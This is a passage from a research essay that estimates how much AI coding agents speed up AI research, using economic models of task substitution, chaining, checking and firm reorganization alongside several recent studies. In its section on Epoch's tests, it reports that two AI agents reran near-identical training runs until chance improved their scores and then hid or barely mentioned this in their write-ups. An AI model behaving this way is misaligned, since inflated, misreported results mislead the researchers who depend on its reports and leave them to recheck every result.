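| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

The uplift barely changes with σ because two effects nearly cancel. A higher σ makes any given coding speedup more valuable. But it also means that researchers have moved more hours into coding, so less of the eightfold increase came from working faster. Near σ = 1, raising σ by one unit changes the natural logarithm of U by approximately

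w(1 − w) × ((ln M)²/2 − ln M)

This is zero when M is e², or about 7.4. At 8 it is only 0.02, a change of about 2% in the uplift.

Kwa calls this a mathematical coincidence, and it will not last if code output keeps rising. If output rises thirtyfold, the same equations give an uplift of about 3.5 when σ is 0.5 and about 8.5 when σ is 2.

The result is much more sensitive to w, the share of their time that researchers spent coding before AI. At σ = 1 the uplift is 8^w, which is 2.83 if w is one half but only 2 if it is one third. Kwa says he is very unsure of this share and uses one half for simplicity.

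The eightfold figure rules out strictly fixed proportions and also limits how low σ can be. Kwa thinks researchers still spend more than 17% of their time coding and that AI makes coding less than 23 times faster, which puts σ at 0.5 or more. Records of how people at Anthropic spend their time would narrow the range further. Hale (2026), in *Anthropic says its workforce has been getting older*, reports that employees there now spend more time in meetings. That would fit a σ below 1 if the time came out of coding, but growing companies often hold more meetings anyway.

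### How much of the new code counts

These calculations treat every line of code as equally valuable and equally easy to speed up. Kwa instead divided code into low-stakes and high-stakes work and assumed that AI helps much less with high-stakes work. If each took half of coding time before AI, an eightfold increase in output implies that AI makes low-stakes coding 22.6 times faster and high-stakes coding 2.8 times faster. The uplift is then 2.49. Other plausible divisions give 2.33 to 2.66, and Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5.

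If σ = 1 and coding took up half of the old week, an uplift of 2 requires four times as much useful code. In the simpler version of the model, Kwa's conclusion therefore holds if at least half of the new code is as good as the old.

AI may use more lines to do the same job. In METR's early-2025 experiment, ten developers completed tasks both with and without AI, and their code was 1.22 to 2.57 times as long with it. Adjusting by 1.83, near the middle of that range, would reduce the eightfold increase in output per contributor to about 4.4, and the version with two kinds of code then gives an uplift of 1.84 to 2.08. Kwa doubts that wordiness explains more than about a factor of two. Output per contributor was already 2.5 times the old level in late 2025, when AI wrote most of the code. It rose to 5.8 times in the next quarter and 8 times in the one after, although the newer models did not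 seem much wordier.

Some of the code may be new but matter little. Kwa says that people at METR have redone a project's entire statistical method for a single check. He argues that even this code has a minimum value, because people who choose to spend an hour on it presumably think that is a better use of the hour than writing core code by hand. If AI makes them up to 25 times faster, that hour produces code that would have taken up to 25 hours without AI, so each hour of work replaced must be worth at least 4% of an hour of core coding.

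That argument, like the whole calculation, assumes that people use their time well. Writing code with an agent can be more fun than reading results or planning the next experiment, and people are poor judges of how much the agent helps. In METR's early-2025 experiment, developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. Inexperience with the tools explains part of that mistake, and Anthropic's staff have far more practice. But if researchers write code because they enjoy it, the amount they write is weak evidence of its value.

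Kwa also assumes that other work goes at its old speed, which he describes as pessimistic. If AI made that work 1.3 times faster, the simple estimate would rise from 2.83 to 3.22. But agents can slow other work. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) studied 718 companies and found that agents increased coding productivity more than they increased the output of finished software. Reviews took longer, and reviewers sent back a larger share of the changes. Anthropic reports that human code review has become a bottleneck there too. If extra review made all other work take 25% longer, the simple estimate would fall to 2.53.

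Others at METR disagree with Kwa about how much these problems matter in combination. His colleague Nate Rush suggested AI code might be 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it might have very little value. Eight times as much code would then be less than three times as much useful code, which would imply an uplift of about 1.6. Rush also questioned whose output the figure covers, since code from people who build products may be weak evidence about research. He agreed that AI could plausibly have doubled a researcher's productivity, but thought Kwa was relying too heavily on a single measure.

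## Removing a task compared with speeding it up

In Amdahl's formula, removing a task is the limit of speeding it up. As the speedup s grows, p/s approaches zero and the overall speedup approaches 1/(1 − p). In practice, removing a task differs from speeding it up because removal can also eliminate the work around the task, and someone may have to check whatever replaced it.

### A ten-day research cycle

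Suppose a team needs ten days for each round of an experiment. An engineer spends four days writing code and one day handing it over to a researcher. The experiment then runs for three days, and the researcher spends two days analyzing the results.

| Change | Coding | Hand-off | Checking | Experiment | Analysis | Total days | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 10 | 1.00 |
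| Coding four times faster | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 7 | 1.43 |
| Coding instantaneous | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 1.67 |
| Coding and hand-off removed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 2.00 |
| Both removed, checking added | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 7 | 1.43 |

With a task share of 0.4 for coding, the formula gives a maximum speedup of 1.67. An agent that writes the code and starts the experiment itself exceeds that maximum because it also removes the hand-offs. A forecaster who expected this could have counted hand-offs as part of the task, used a share of 0.5, and got 2.0 from the same formula. The mistake is in how the forecaster defined the task, and it is easy to make when timesheets list coding and hand-offs separately.

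Checking can cancel the gain. If it takes c days, the cycle lasts 5 + c days, so replacing the engineer's work beats instantaneous coding only if checking takes less than a day. If checking takes two days, the team does no better than one whose engineer codes four times faster. The team with the agent could still reach 2.0 if it eliminated the checks, but the other team could never exceed 1.67 by speeding up coding alone.

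### Why AT&T took decades to replace its operators

AT&T, which dominated American telephone service for most of the twentieth century, took decades to automate the narrow task of connecting calls. *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2021) traces the change through company records. Almon Strowger invented an automatic telephone switch in 1889. AT&T installed its first dial telephones in Norfolk, Virginia, in 1919, and replaced its last local operators in 1978, on Santa Catalina Island in California.

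An operator connected a call by plugging a wire into a switchboard. The same operator also timed the call, wrote the billing ticket and helped callers who did not know how to reach someone. Other operators looked up numbers or dealt with faulty lines. AT&T had designed its telephones, numbers and directories for callers who would speak to a person. Operators were also AT&T's main variable cost, so they affected its prices, which regulators had to approve.

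AT&T had good reasons to automate telephone switching. A network with 45,000 subscribers has over a billion possible connections, and the number of operators the company needed grew faster than the network. By the 1920s, operators made up more than half of its workforce. In 1917, when AT&T began to recommend automatic switching for large cities, its engineers expected to need 70 to 80% fewer operators.

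Before callers could dial, AT&T had to change much of the telephone system. In large cities, people asked for an exchange by name and then gave a four-digit number, which would not work on a dial that had only digits. AT&T put letters next to the digits so that callers could dial a three-character code for the exchange. It also needed switchboards that could pass calls between manual and automatic exchanges, and new ways to handle emergencies and requests for information. Local exchanges had to rewire their equipment, and some moved to new buildings. They hired people to maintain the machines, plus temporary operators for the months before each changeover. The company taught the public to dial through newspapers, radio and short films in cinemas.

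Some of the operators' work moved to customers, who now dialed their own calls, and some businesses may have hired secretaries to dial for them. A study of AT&T's payroll would have counted that work as eliminated. A laboratory can make the same mistake if it counts an engineer's work as eliminated when an agent takes over the coding, but the researcher who receives the results has to work out what the code did.

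Reorganization explains only part of the 90 years. AT&T's trials in the early 1900s brought no real savings and no better service than operators gave, and automatic switches took about another decade to match operators on speed and accuracy. Dial service then spread to 32% of the company's network by 1930 and 60% by 1940. Feigenbaum and Gross think the rest of the rollout took so long mainly because small exchanges had little to gain. The organizational delay therefore came mostly before 1919, and it is hard to separate from the technical delay because some of the engineering went into making the switch fit the existing network.

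Machines can replace people quickly when a task has few links to other work. Automatic washers and dryers, for example, took over laundry without much else having to change. Coding in a laboratory may be closer to telephone call switching, which had many links to other work. The person who writes the code for an experiment often also notices problems in the data, decides what to record and later explains odd results. A laboratory that hands the coding to an agent must find someone else to do these things, or an agent that can do them reliably.

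### When freed time improves the remaining tasks

So far, the ten-day example has counted only time, but removing a task can also improve the rest of the work. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) models a job in which the qualities of the tasks multiply, so one bad task spoils the whole result. The name goes back to a 1993 paper by the economist Michael Kremer and refers to the small rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. When a machine takes over a task in this model, the worker spreads the freed time over the remaining tasks and can do them better.

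For example, suppose a project has four tasks and a researcher spends ten days on each. Each task has a quality of 1, quality rises in proportion to the time spent, and the project's value is the product of the four qualities. If a machine does one task as well as the researcher did, the researcher can spend 13.3 days on each of the other three, which raises the project's value from 1 to (4/3)³, or about 2.37. Amdahl's formula would give a speedup of only 40/30, or about 1.33. The project's value would still rise if the quality of the machine's work were as low as 0.43.

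This result depends heavily on how much extra time improves the remaining tasks. If quality rises only with the square root of the time spent, the value of the project rises to 1.54 instead of 2.37, and a machine that does its task half as well as the researcher makes the project worse. If extra time does not improve the remaining tasks at all, the researcher gains only the ten days saved.

Gans and Goldfarb also find that automation may be profitable only if a firm automates several tasks together, even if the machines improve gradually. In the example where quality rises in proportion to time, automating a second task lets the researcher spend 20 days on each of the remaining two, and the value rises to 4. If automating each task costs 1.4 units of value, automating one loses money because it adds only 1.37, while automating two is profitable because it adds 3 and costs 2.8. A laboratory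 that tried agents on one task at a time would miss this gain, like the firm in the earlier example that bought new computers without reorganizing.

They also find that workers' income can rise when machines take over part of a job, because the tasks that people still do become more valuable. For the same reason, measures that add up how exposed each task is to automation will overstate job losses.

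### When the remaining tasks hold back progress

The model of research budgets by Benjamin Jones, which came up earlier, also covers machines that take over people's tasks. How much faster a field could progress depends on three things: the share of tasks machines do, how good they are at them, and how strongly the other tasks hold back the result. Let s be the machines' current share of research spending and r the fraction of people's tasks that people would still do. The rate of progress can then rise at most by a factor of

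(r(1 − s))^(1/(σ−1))

where σ is the elasticity of substitution from the uplift formula. In American and other rich-country data, s is about one third. The table compares the ceilings for σ = 0, which is Amdahl's formula, with those for σ = 0.5, which Jones considers typical.

| Share of people's tasks that machines take over | Ceiling if σ = 0 | Ceiling if σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 | 2.25 |
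| 25% | 2 | 4 |
| 50% | 3 | 9 |
| 90% | 15 | 225 |

In this model, the share of tasks that machines take over soon matters more than how productive they are at a few. With σ at 0.5, progress cannot speed up tenfold until machines take over roughly half of the tasks that people do now. If they take over 60%, they must become about 100 times more productive to reach a tenfold speedup, but at 80% they need to become only 10 times more productive.

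Handing over a task isn't valuable in itself, though. If machines are only just worth using, a laboratory could give them every task and still make no faster progress, because it would spend as much on the machines as it had on people.

These ceilings are generous because they assume that every research machine, including microscopes and particle accelerators, becomes infinitely good. If AI improves only half of the work that machines do now, the ceiling in the top right of the table falls from 2.25 to 1.44. The estimate of σ also comes from an earlier study of how the mix of people on a research team affects its output, across hundreds of fields, and may not hold when machines replace some of those people. Applying the model to an AI laboratory would require knowing which tasks machines can do. Epoch AI has started to document this with a list of over sixty AI research tasks, each rated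 from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it.

Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti (2026) reach a more cautious result for the economy as a whole. In their "weak links" model, tasks are complements and output depends most on the slowest-improving ones, which are those people still do. According to Agrawal and colleagues' summary, growth eventually speeds up, but output is only 4% above its old path after 20 years and 19% after 40. In related work, Jones calculates that output would rise by only 50% even if machines did all cognitive work for free. Amdahl's formula gives the same result for a task share of one third, which is about cognitive work's share of the economy.

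The optimistic and cautious models all treat tasks as complements, but they differ in how much the remaining tasks improve once the others are automated. In the O-ring model, people do the remaining tasks better as they spend more time on them. In the weak-links model, those tasks keep improving slowly and hold the economy back for decades. The results also apply at different scales, since a single project can gain a lot from freeing up time once, while an economy needs improvement year after year.

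In a laboratory, whether removing a task helps more than speeding it up probably depends on the task. A three-day training run takes three days however much attention the researcher pays to it. But a researcher who no longer writes code could spend the four days saved on choosing a better experiment. If that raised the share of experiments that give useful results from one in five to two in five, the team would get twice as many useful results from the same computers. Nobody seems to have measured whether extra time would help that much.

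### Which research tasks agents can take over

By late 2026, agents could do nearly all the engineering in a research project, but they were poor at deciding what to do when an idea failed. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence. The researchers gave an agent the main question from each of two unpublished papers, then asked original authors to review the results as they would conference submissions. One question was about the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when the input to a model for tabular data no longer resembles what the model was built for.

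Each agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use and its own budget for computing. It could search the web but could not find the answer there. The agents reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments without help. People stepped in to fix a bug in the software that ran the agents, to extend the deadline by a day and to ask for clearer writing. Nine of the eleven colleagues who answered a question about this beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they could not fix.

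The reviewers rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. They thought the agents' first ideas were reasonable and much like their own, but the agents had dropped those ideas after small, weak tests. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other ruled out six approaches within 14 hours, with 110 hours left, and then wrote a paper arguing that what it was looking for did not exist. AI reviewers pointed out many of the same faults, and the agents responded mostly by adding caveats. Both agents spent less than half of their budget for model use.

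Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI system had written them. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. But they saw most of the same failures when they repeated one of the tests with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different software. That agent had the opposite problem with its budget, using up all $3,000 in just over two days.

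*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by Epoch AI with a measurable goal. Epoch asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to invent a better way to train a model after its main training. Each system had 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access. Epoch compared the results with a recent method, developed by people, in which a model learns from its earlier mistakes. Neither system had seen the paper describing that method.

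Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous count, but 15% after adjusting for how much its technique slowed training. It seems to have achieved this by copying older methods. Fable 5 made no real improvement. Both reran almost identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and their write-ups hid this or barely mentioned it. Epoch's researchers had to check every result themselves.

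Epoch's further tests count against having people supply the ideas and agents carry them out. Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, fell short of the human method's published score even though they had probably seen the method in their training data. Fable 5.1 tried to build the method and gave up after several bad results. Fable 5 also fell short when Epoch gave it the paper. So "engineering" in the study by Kirgis and colleagues means running experiments without help, which is easier than getting a difficult idea to work.

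Other tests support the same conclusion. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), an agent chose its own questions and wrote five papers. AI reviewers rated the papers at or near workshop standard but below main-conference standard, and gave them low marks for novelty. Prime Intellect, an AI company, let agents experiment without internet access and found that none invented a fundamentally new method.

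Yi and Gosai (2026), in *Introducing RSI Bench*, report results for newer models on 45 tasks in AI research. Each task starts from a working solution, and the score is the share of the gap between that solution and a perfect result that the agent closes. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, closed 29.7% of the gap on average. On tasks about a model's main training, no model averaged more than 6.2%. A perfect result is not always possible, so these scores do not measure what share of the work a laboratory could hand over. They are rising quickly, however. GPT-6 Astra, released about a month before GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 24.9%.

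Agents do better where a program can score each attempt. Kirgis and colleagues list several cases in which agents beat human experts, such as finding faster ways to train a small language model. According to The Decoder, GPT-5.6 Sol also took on a larger job at OpenAI, carrying out the later training of a smaller model, Luna, from a fairly vague prompt. OpenAI said this saved its researchers several weeks. If most of a laboratory's progress comes from work with a clear score, the agents' poor judgment on open questions may matter less than these studies suggest.

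In the ten-day cycle, a laboratory could plausibly remove the coding and the hand-off, while a person would still choose the experiment, interpret the result and do some checking. How much checking is worthwhile depends on what happens when the code is wrong. Suppose the team skips checking, and every fault in the agent's code shows up in the analysis, so the team has to repeat the five days. If one attempt in five is faulty, a sound result takes 6.25 days on average. If the team instead runs checks that take two days and catch every fault, a sound result takes 7.5 days on average, including the time to check each new version. On these figures, checking saves time only if more than 40% of attempts are faulty.

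But that calculation assumes that faults are noticed without checking. Epoch's agents had inflated their scores by picking lucky runs, and someone who read only the write-ups would have counted those runs as successes. A laboratory can't skip the checks for such errors, although it may be able to spread the effort by having one check cover several steps.

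## Why gains arrive in jumps when AI takes over runs of steps

Checking an agent's work once, after five steps, usually takes less time than checking it after every step. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) builds an economic model around this saving. In the model, AI can improve for a long time with little effect until it is good enough to take over a longer run of steps. After that, each further improvement saves much more time than before.

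### One check for several steps

The model treats work as a fixed sequence of steps. In a manual step, a person does the work without AI. In an augmented step, AI does the work, and a person writes the request and checks the result. In an automated step, AI passes its output to another AI step without anyone checking it. An AI chain is a run of automated steps followed by one augmented step, so a person checks only the final output. For example, a data scientist might ask AI to find data, analyze it and draft a report, and then check only the report.

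If the check finds a fault, AI starts the chain again. The expected amount of a person's time that a chain of n steps takes is

t / (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ)

Here t is the time needed to request and check the last step once, and each q is the probability that AI gets that step right. If three steps each succeed 90% of the time, a whole attempt succeeds 73% of the time, and the person needs 1.37 attempts on average. A longer chain fails more often because one bad step spoils the result, as in the O-ring model, but each attempt still needs only one check.

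Demirer and colleagues give an example with three steps. The table treats their units of time as hours.

| Step | By hand | One request and check | AI's success rate | Expected time with AI on this step alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 25 | 25 | 95% | 26.3 |
| Second | 6 | 3.5 | 30% | 11.7 |
| Third | 8 | 4 | 90% | 4.4 |

If each step is assigned separately, the first two should go to a person and the third to AI, for a total of 35.4 hours. If AI does all three as a chain, they take 4/(0.95 × 0.3 × 0.9), or 15.6 hours.

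AI does the second step even though a person could do it in about half the time AI would need on its own. Chaining it with only the third step would take 14.8 hours, compared with 10.4 hours for doing the two separately. But the first step takes 25 hours to do or check separately, and AI nearly always gets it right. Giving the second step to AI lets the chain include the first step and avoids those 25 hours.

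The economist Peyman Shahidi warns in Burnham's *How AI is reshaping workflows and redefining jobs* that a single very hard step can undermine a whole chain. In this example, that happens only if AI's success rate on the second step falls below about 12%.

The model keeps the steps in a fixed order. If a person could do the second step first and then give the other two to AI as a chain, the work would take only 10.7 hours. A laboratory might do this by making the hard choices about an experiment in advance and writing them down for the agent.

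### The same steps in a different order

A job is fragmented if the steps AI does well are scattered among steps it does badly. Demirer and colleagues compare lecturing with tutoring. A lecturer does background research, drafts slides and writes examples one after another, so AI could do these steps as a chain. A tutor does similar things between a student's questions, so AI could chain few of the steps together.

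The paper's numerical example has two easy steps and two hard ones. An easy step takes eight hours by hand. Each AI attempt at it takes six hours to request and check, and 70% of attempts succeed. A hard step takes six hours by hand or 3.5 hours per AI attempt, and 30% of attempts succeed. On its own, even an easy step is slightly faster by hand, because getting a successful result from AI takes an average of 6/0.7, or about 8.6, hours.

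If the steps alternate between easy and hard, no chain saves time, so people do everything by hand in 28 hours. If the two easy steps come first, AI can do them as a chain in 6/(0.7 × 0.7), or 12.2 hours, instead of the 16 they take by hand, and the total falls to 24.2 hours. A static bottleneck estimate would be the same for both workflows, because they have the same task shares and the same speedup on each task.

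The economists also derive a fragmentation index, which approximates the cost of the best arrangement. In a simple case, where every check takes one hour and every step takes at least an hour by hand, the order of the steps affects the index only through the sum

q₁q₂ + q₂q₃ + … + qₙ₋₁qₙ

A higher sum means less fragmentation, and the sum is highest when the steps AI does reliably are next to each other. In that case, the index is always between a quarter and five quarters of the true minimum cost. This range is precise enough to identify badly arranged workflows, but not to forecast a speedup.

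### Reorganization thresholds

Demirer and colleagues represent AI's improvement as a rise in its quality, a number between 0 and 1. AI's success rate on a step is this number raised to the power of the step's difficulty. In their example, a hard step with difficulty 11 takes six hours by hand, and the easy step that follows, with difficulty 1, takes eight. Each request to AI, including checking the result, takes 3.5 hours for the hard step and four for the easy one.

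| AI quality | Fastest arrangement | Hours | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | Both steps by hand | 14.0 | 1.00 |
| 0.70 | AI does the easy step | 11.7 | 1.20 |
| 0.90 | AI does the easy step | 10.4 | 1.34 |
| 0.95 | AI does both as a chain | 7.4 | 1.89 |
| 0.99 | AI does both as a chain | 4.5 | 3.10 |

Raising quality from 0.5 to 0.7 saves 2.3 hours, but raising it from 0.7 to 0.9 saves only 1.3 more, because the easy step already succeeds most of the time and a person still does the hard one. At a quality of about 0.92, the chain becomes the faster arrangement. An extra 0.01 of quality saves about three minutes just below this reorganization threshold and about an hour and a quarter just above it, because above the threshold it makes both steps more reliable and the hard step's success rate rises steeply.

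Someone who measured the gains up to 0.9 would probably forecast shrinking gains beyond it, and testing AI on each step separately would not correct the forecast. Even with perfect AI, requests and checks would take 7.5 hours if it were used one step at a time, a speedup of 1.87. Having it run a chain of steps would cut the time to four hours, a speedup of 3.5.

The economists prove that this pattern is general. The return to better AI never rises while the arrangement stays the same, and it almost always jumps when the arrangement changes. Later jumps are not necessarily larger than earlier ones.

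The paper presents its model as an explanation of the productivity J-curve, but the model explains only the slow start and the later acceleration. It has no dip like the one caused by unrecorded investment, because it counts all the time spent and a firm can always keep its old arrangement. Recording that investment would correct the J-curve that comes from accounting, but it would not help predict the jumps in this model, which depend on how reliable AI is and how the steps fit together.

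The model also leaves out the cost of reorganizing, which could make the jumps sharper. Without that cost, the firm switches at the threshold, where the two arrangements take the same time, so only the rate of improvement jumps. Suppose instead that the firm in the example reorganizes only once the chain would save two hours. It would wait until quality reached about 0.94, when its time would fall at once from 10.2 hours to 8.2.

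In the long run, firms in the model can also redraw jobs, which may create more thresholds. A broad job avoids hand-offs, but the employer pays for all of the worker's skills even when the worker is using only one. AI can reduce both the cost of hand-offs and the skills a job requires, so the model does not predict whether jobs will become broader or narrower.

### Evidence from occupations and business processes

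Demirer and colleagues looked for signs of chaining in two datasets. The first covers 872 occupations in O*NET, a US database of about 18,000 work tasks. Human raters had already judged that a language model could at least halve the time needed for 44% of the tasks. Anthropic's data on millions of conversations with Claude indicated that people were actually using it for 13% of the tasks.

O*NET does not record the order of tasks, so the economists used a language model, GPT-5-mini, to put each occupation's tasks in a sensible sequence. They tested the method on 345 business processes whose order practitioners had written down. The model put 70% of neighboring pairs in the right order, compared with 50% by chance. It did about as well on neighboring steps in records of real cases, such as police fines and hospital treatment for sepsis.

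The second dataset is a catalogue of 525 groups of business processes, in which practitioners recorded the order of the steps. It had no information on AI, so the economists matched each step to the most similar O*NET task. Only 15% of steps had a close enough match, and the economists counted the rest as having no AI use.

The economists' first prediction was that tasks done with AI would cluster together. In O*NET, runs of these tasks averaged 1.45 tasks, longer than when the economists shuffled the order at random. The language model that ordered the tasks might have caused this by putting similar ones next to each other, but runs were also longer than chance in the business processes, where people had recorded the order. Runs there averaged 1.16 steps. With averages this low, most runs in both datasets were single steps.

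The second prediction was that a task would be more likely to go to AI if its neighbor did. In O*NET, it was about 11 percentage points more likely, or 5 to 6 when the economists compared tasks within the same family of occupations. Tasks two places away made little difference. These results fit the model, but neighboring tasks may also go to AI together because they use similar skills or involve the same kind of document.

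The evidence was mixed for the third prediction, that fragmented workflows would use less AI. In the business processes, an increase of one standard deviation in fragmentation was associated with 0.26 to 0.35 standard deviations less AI use, among processes with the same share of suitable steps. The link stayed negative when the economists changed how close a match they required, but its size varied several-fold. They found no clear link in O*NET, although the February 2026 version of the paper had reported one, so this is the least secure of the three findings.

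The economists stress that all three results are associations. The data also do not show anyone delegating a chain, because two neighboring tasks count as a run if people use Claude for both, even if different people do so in separate conversations and check every answer. The data do not follow firms as AI improves, so they cannot be used to test whether reorganization thresholds exist.

### Failures that are not independent

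The chain formula multiplies the success rates of the steps, which is correct only if failures are independent. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) argues that linked errors make long runs fail more often than the formula implies, but this does not follow if each step's failure rate stays the same. For example, two steps that each fail 10% of the time both succeed 81% of the time if their failures are independent, and 90% of the time if they always fail together.

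Evidence on longer tasks is hard to interpret. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent's risk of failure stays constant throughout a task, which leads to the same kind of multiplication. Ord later concluded that the risk probably declines during a task. If so, adding steps to a long chain lowers the chance of success less than the formula implies. However, *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) points out that a mixture of easier and harder tasks would produce the same data even if the risk within each task were constant.

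Such a mixture would make chains less useful, because the formula also assumes that every new attempt has the same chance of success. If all projects have a 25% chance per attempt, the average project needs four attempts. If half have a 45% chance and half have 5%, the average success rate is still 25%, but the average project needs about 11 attempts. A sensible team would give up on the harder projects and do them by hand, losing part of the expected gain.

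*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) also found that models do worse when they can still see their own past errors, and that asking them to check themselves does not fully solve the problem. Limiting their view to recent steps helped, but this works only if the task does not depend on anything earlier.

### When long chains are harder to check

In the three-step example, checking the first step directly takes 25 hours, yet a four-hour check of the final output is assumed to reveal any fault in that step. If the final check took more than about nine hours, giving each step separately to whoever does it faster would be faster than the three-step chain. Demirer and colleagues acknowledge that longer chains may take longer to check, but note that chaining still helps as long as the extra checking for each added step takes less time than doing that step separately.

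Suppose a research analysis has six steps that each take four hours by hand, 24 hours in total. AI succeeds at each step 90% of the time, and checking one step takes an hour. The table shows the expected hours of a person's time if checking a chain of steps always takes an hour, and if each step after the first adds to the checking time.

| When the researcher checks | Always one hour | 30 minutes more per added step | One hour more per added step |
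|---|---|---|---|
| After every step | 6.7 | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| After every two steps | 3.7 | 5.6 | 7.4 |
| After every three steps | 2.7 | 5.5 | 8.2 |
| Only at the end | 1.9 | 6.6 | 11.3 |

If a check always takes an hour, however many steps it covers, checking only at the end is fastest, with a speedup of almost 13. If each added step lengthens the check by half an hour, checking twice is fastest, and the speedup falls to 4.4. If each added step lengthens it by an hour, chaining steps only wastes time, and the best speedup is 3.6.

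Another assumption of the model is that checks catch every error. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) treats deeper checks as requiring more effort. A quick look finds obvious errors, but finding others may require an expert or an independent recalculation. If the researcher checks the six-step chain for an hour at the end but catches only half of the faulty results, about 31% of the accepted results will be wrong. The expected time still falls from 1.9 hours to 1.3, because the researcher accepts some faulty work instead of sending it back. A laboratory that measured only hours per finished analysis would see the speedup rise from about 13-fold to 18-fold.

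*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) predicts that as agents take on longer tasks, people's capacity to check the work will become scarce, and firms will commonly have a strong incentive to use it unchecked. Review queues in companies are one sign of that scarcity.

AI's own work is free in the model, but a failed attempt in a laboratory may use up an expensive training run. Suppose the fourth of the six steps is such a run and every check takes an hour and catches every fault. If the researcher checks only at the end, the analysis needs 1.88 runs on average. Adding a check after the third step reduces this to 1.37 but adds about 52 minutes of the researcher's time.

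## What happens when firms redesign work around AI

If the chaining model is right, two firms with the same AI tools can get very different results depending on how they arrange their work. *Mapping AI into Production* (Kim, Kim and Koning, 2026) tested something close to this in a randomized experiment with 515 startups. All the startups had the same tools and technical training, but only about half learned how other companies had reorganized around AI. That half later earned 1.9 times as much revenue as the rest.

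### An experiment with 515 startups

The startups were taking part in a three-month online program run by the business school INSEAD. About half already had a product on the market, and about a third had revenue. Buteau reports in *AI adoption fails when firms cannot map it to work* that each startup received about $25,000 in AI credits and software, plus a three-hour technical class every week, and that a computer then assigned 255 startups to the treatment group and 260 to the control group. The economists balanced the groups by continent, business progress and how much the startups already used AI, according to the plan they registered beforehand, *AI and Early Stage Venture Formation* (Kim, Kim and Koning, 2025).

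The groups differed in what they studied in a one-hour weekly workshop. The control group studied general topics, such as how to define a customer and test an idea cheaply. The treatment group studied companies that had rebuilt their work around AI. One company had automated all eight steps of collecting payments from customers, much like a long AI chain. At another, a single product manager released new features without an engineering team.

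| Outcome | Treated startups compared with the control group |
|---|---|
| Uses found for AI | 44% more |
| Tasks completed | 12% more |
| Likelihood of gaining paying customers | 18% higher |
| Revenue | 1.9 times as much |
| Outside investment sought | 39.5% less |
| Demand for labor | No change |

According to Buteau, both groups used AI about equally for research and writing, and the extra uses were mostly in designing products and running the business. *Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?*, from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, describes one startup in the study that rebuilt the work of its dispatcher, scheduler, bookkeeper and collections staff as a sequence of AI modules.

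The treated startups completed 12% more tasks. Their revenue may have grown much more because the founders chose better tasks. But the revenue gains were largest among the top tenth of startups, only about 25 firms in each group, so the typical startup probably gained much less than the headline figure. Revenue was also a secondary outcome in the registered plan. The main outcomes were the number of AI uses, an index of business progress, and whether the startup still existed six months after the program. The paper came out in March 2026, too early to measure six-month survival.

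Kim and colleagues also estimate that each additional use of AI raised revenue by 26%. This restates the same result, since treated startups found 2.7 more uses on average and 1.26 to the power 2.7 is about 1.9. The estimate assumes that the workshops raised revenue only by leading founders to more uses. That is doubtful, because the workshops also encouraged founders to build AI into their products, and some may have earned more because they had something better to sell. *AI-Native Firms* (Kim and Koning, 2026), a separate observational study, concludes that building AI into the product is one of the main ways startups grow without large teams. A research laboratory that wants to speed up its own work can learn only from the part of the gain that came from changes inside the firm.

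The experiment followed the startups for ten weeks and relied partly on founders' self-reports. *The Mapping Problem*, a blog post on the paper, criticizes it for not measuring errors or work quality. One startup used an AI agent to plan clinical trials, where an unnoticed mistake could be serious.

The treated startups showed no sign of an early dip, unlike the American manufacturers that lost productivity when they adopted AI. Startups have few established routines to disrupt, and among the manufacturers the youngest firms had also done best. The experiment is good evidence that firms with the same tools can gain by learning where to use them, but it provides little evidence about how long a large organization would take to change.

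### A company that ordered its developers to double their output

Large organizations are harder to randomize, so the evidence on them comes mostly from following firms over time. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a software company with several hundred engineers. In June 2025, its chief technology officer told them to use AI to double their productivity within a year. The company counted merged pull requests, which are code changes accepted after review. Developers had no spending limit on commercial AI coding tools.

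The company reached its target in the tenth month. The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. The median pull request also grew from 35 lines to 61, which suggests that developers didn't raise the count by splitting their work into smaller pieces. The number of new features per developer grew faster than the total number of pull requests per developer. Developers worked about one more day a month, which explains at most a fifth of the increase.

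To find out how much of this came from AI, the researchers compared each developer's output before and after starting to use it. They removed trends that affected everyone by comparing these developers with colleagues whose AI use did not change in the same months. Starting to use AI raised a developer's output by about 12%. Output then rose with the total amount of code the developer had written with AI, by about another 31% at April 2026 usage levels. Together, these effects raised output to 1.46 times its level before AI.

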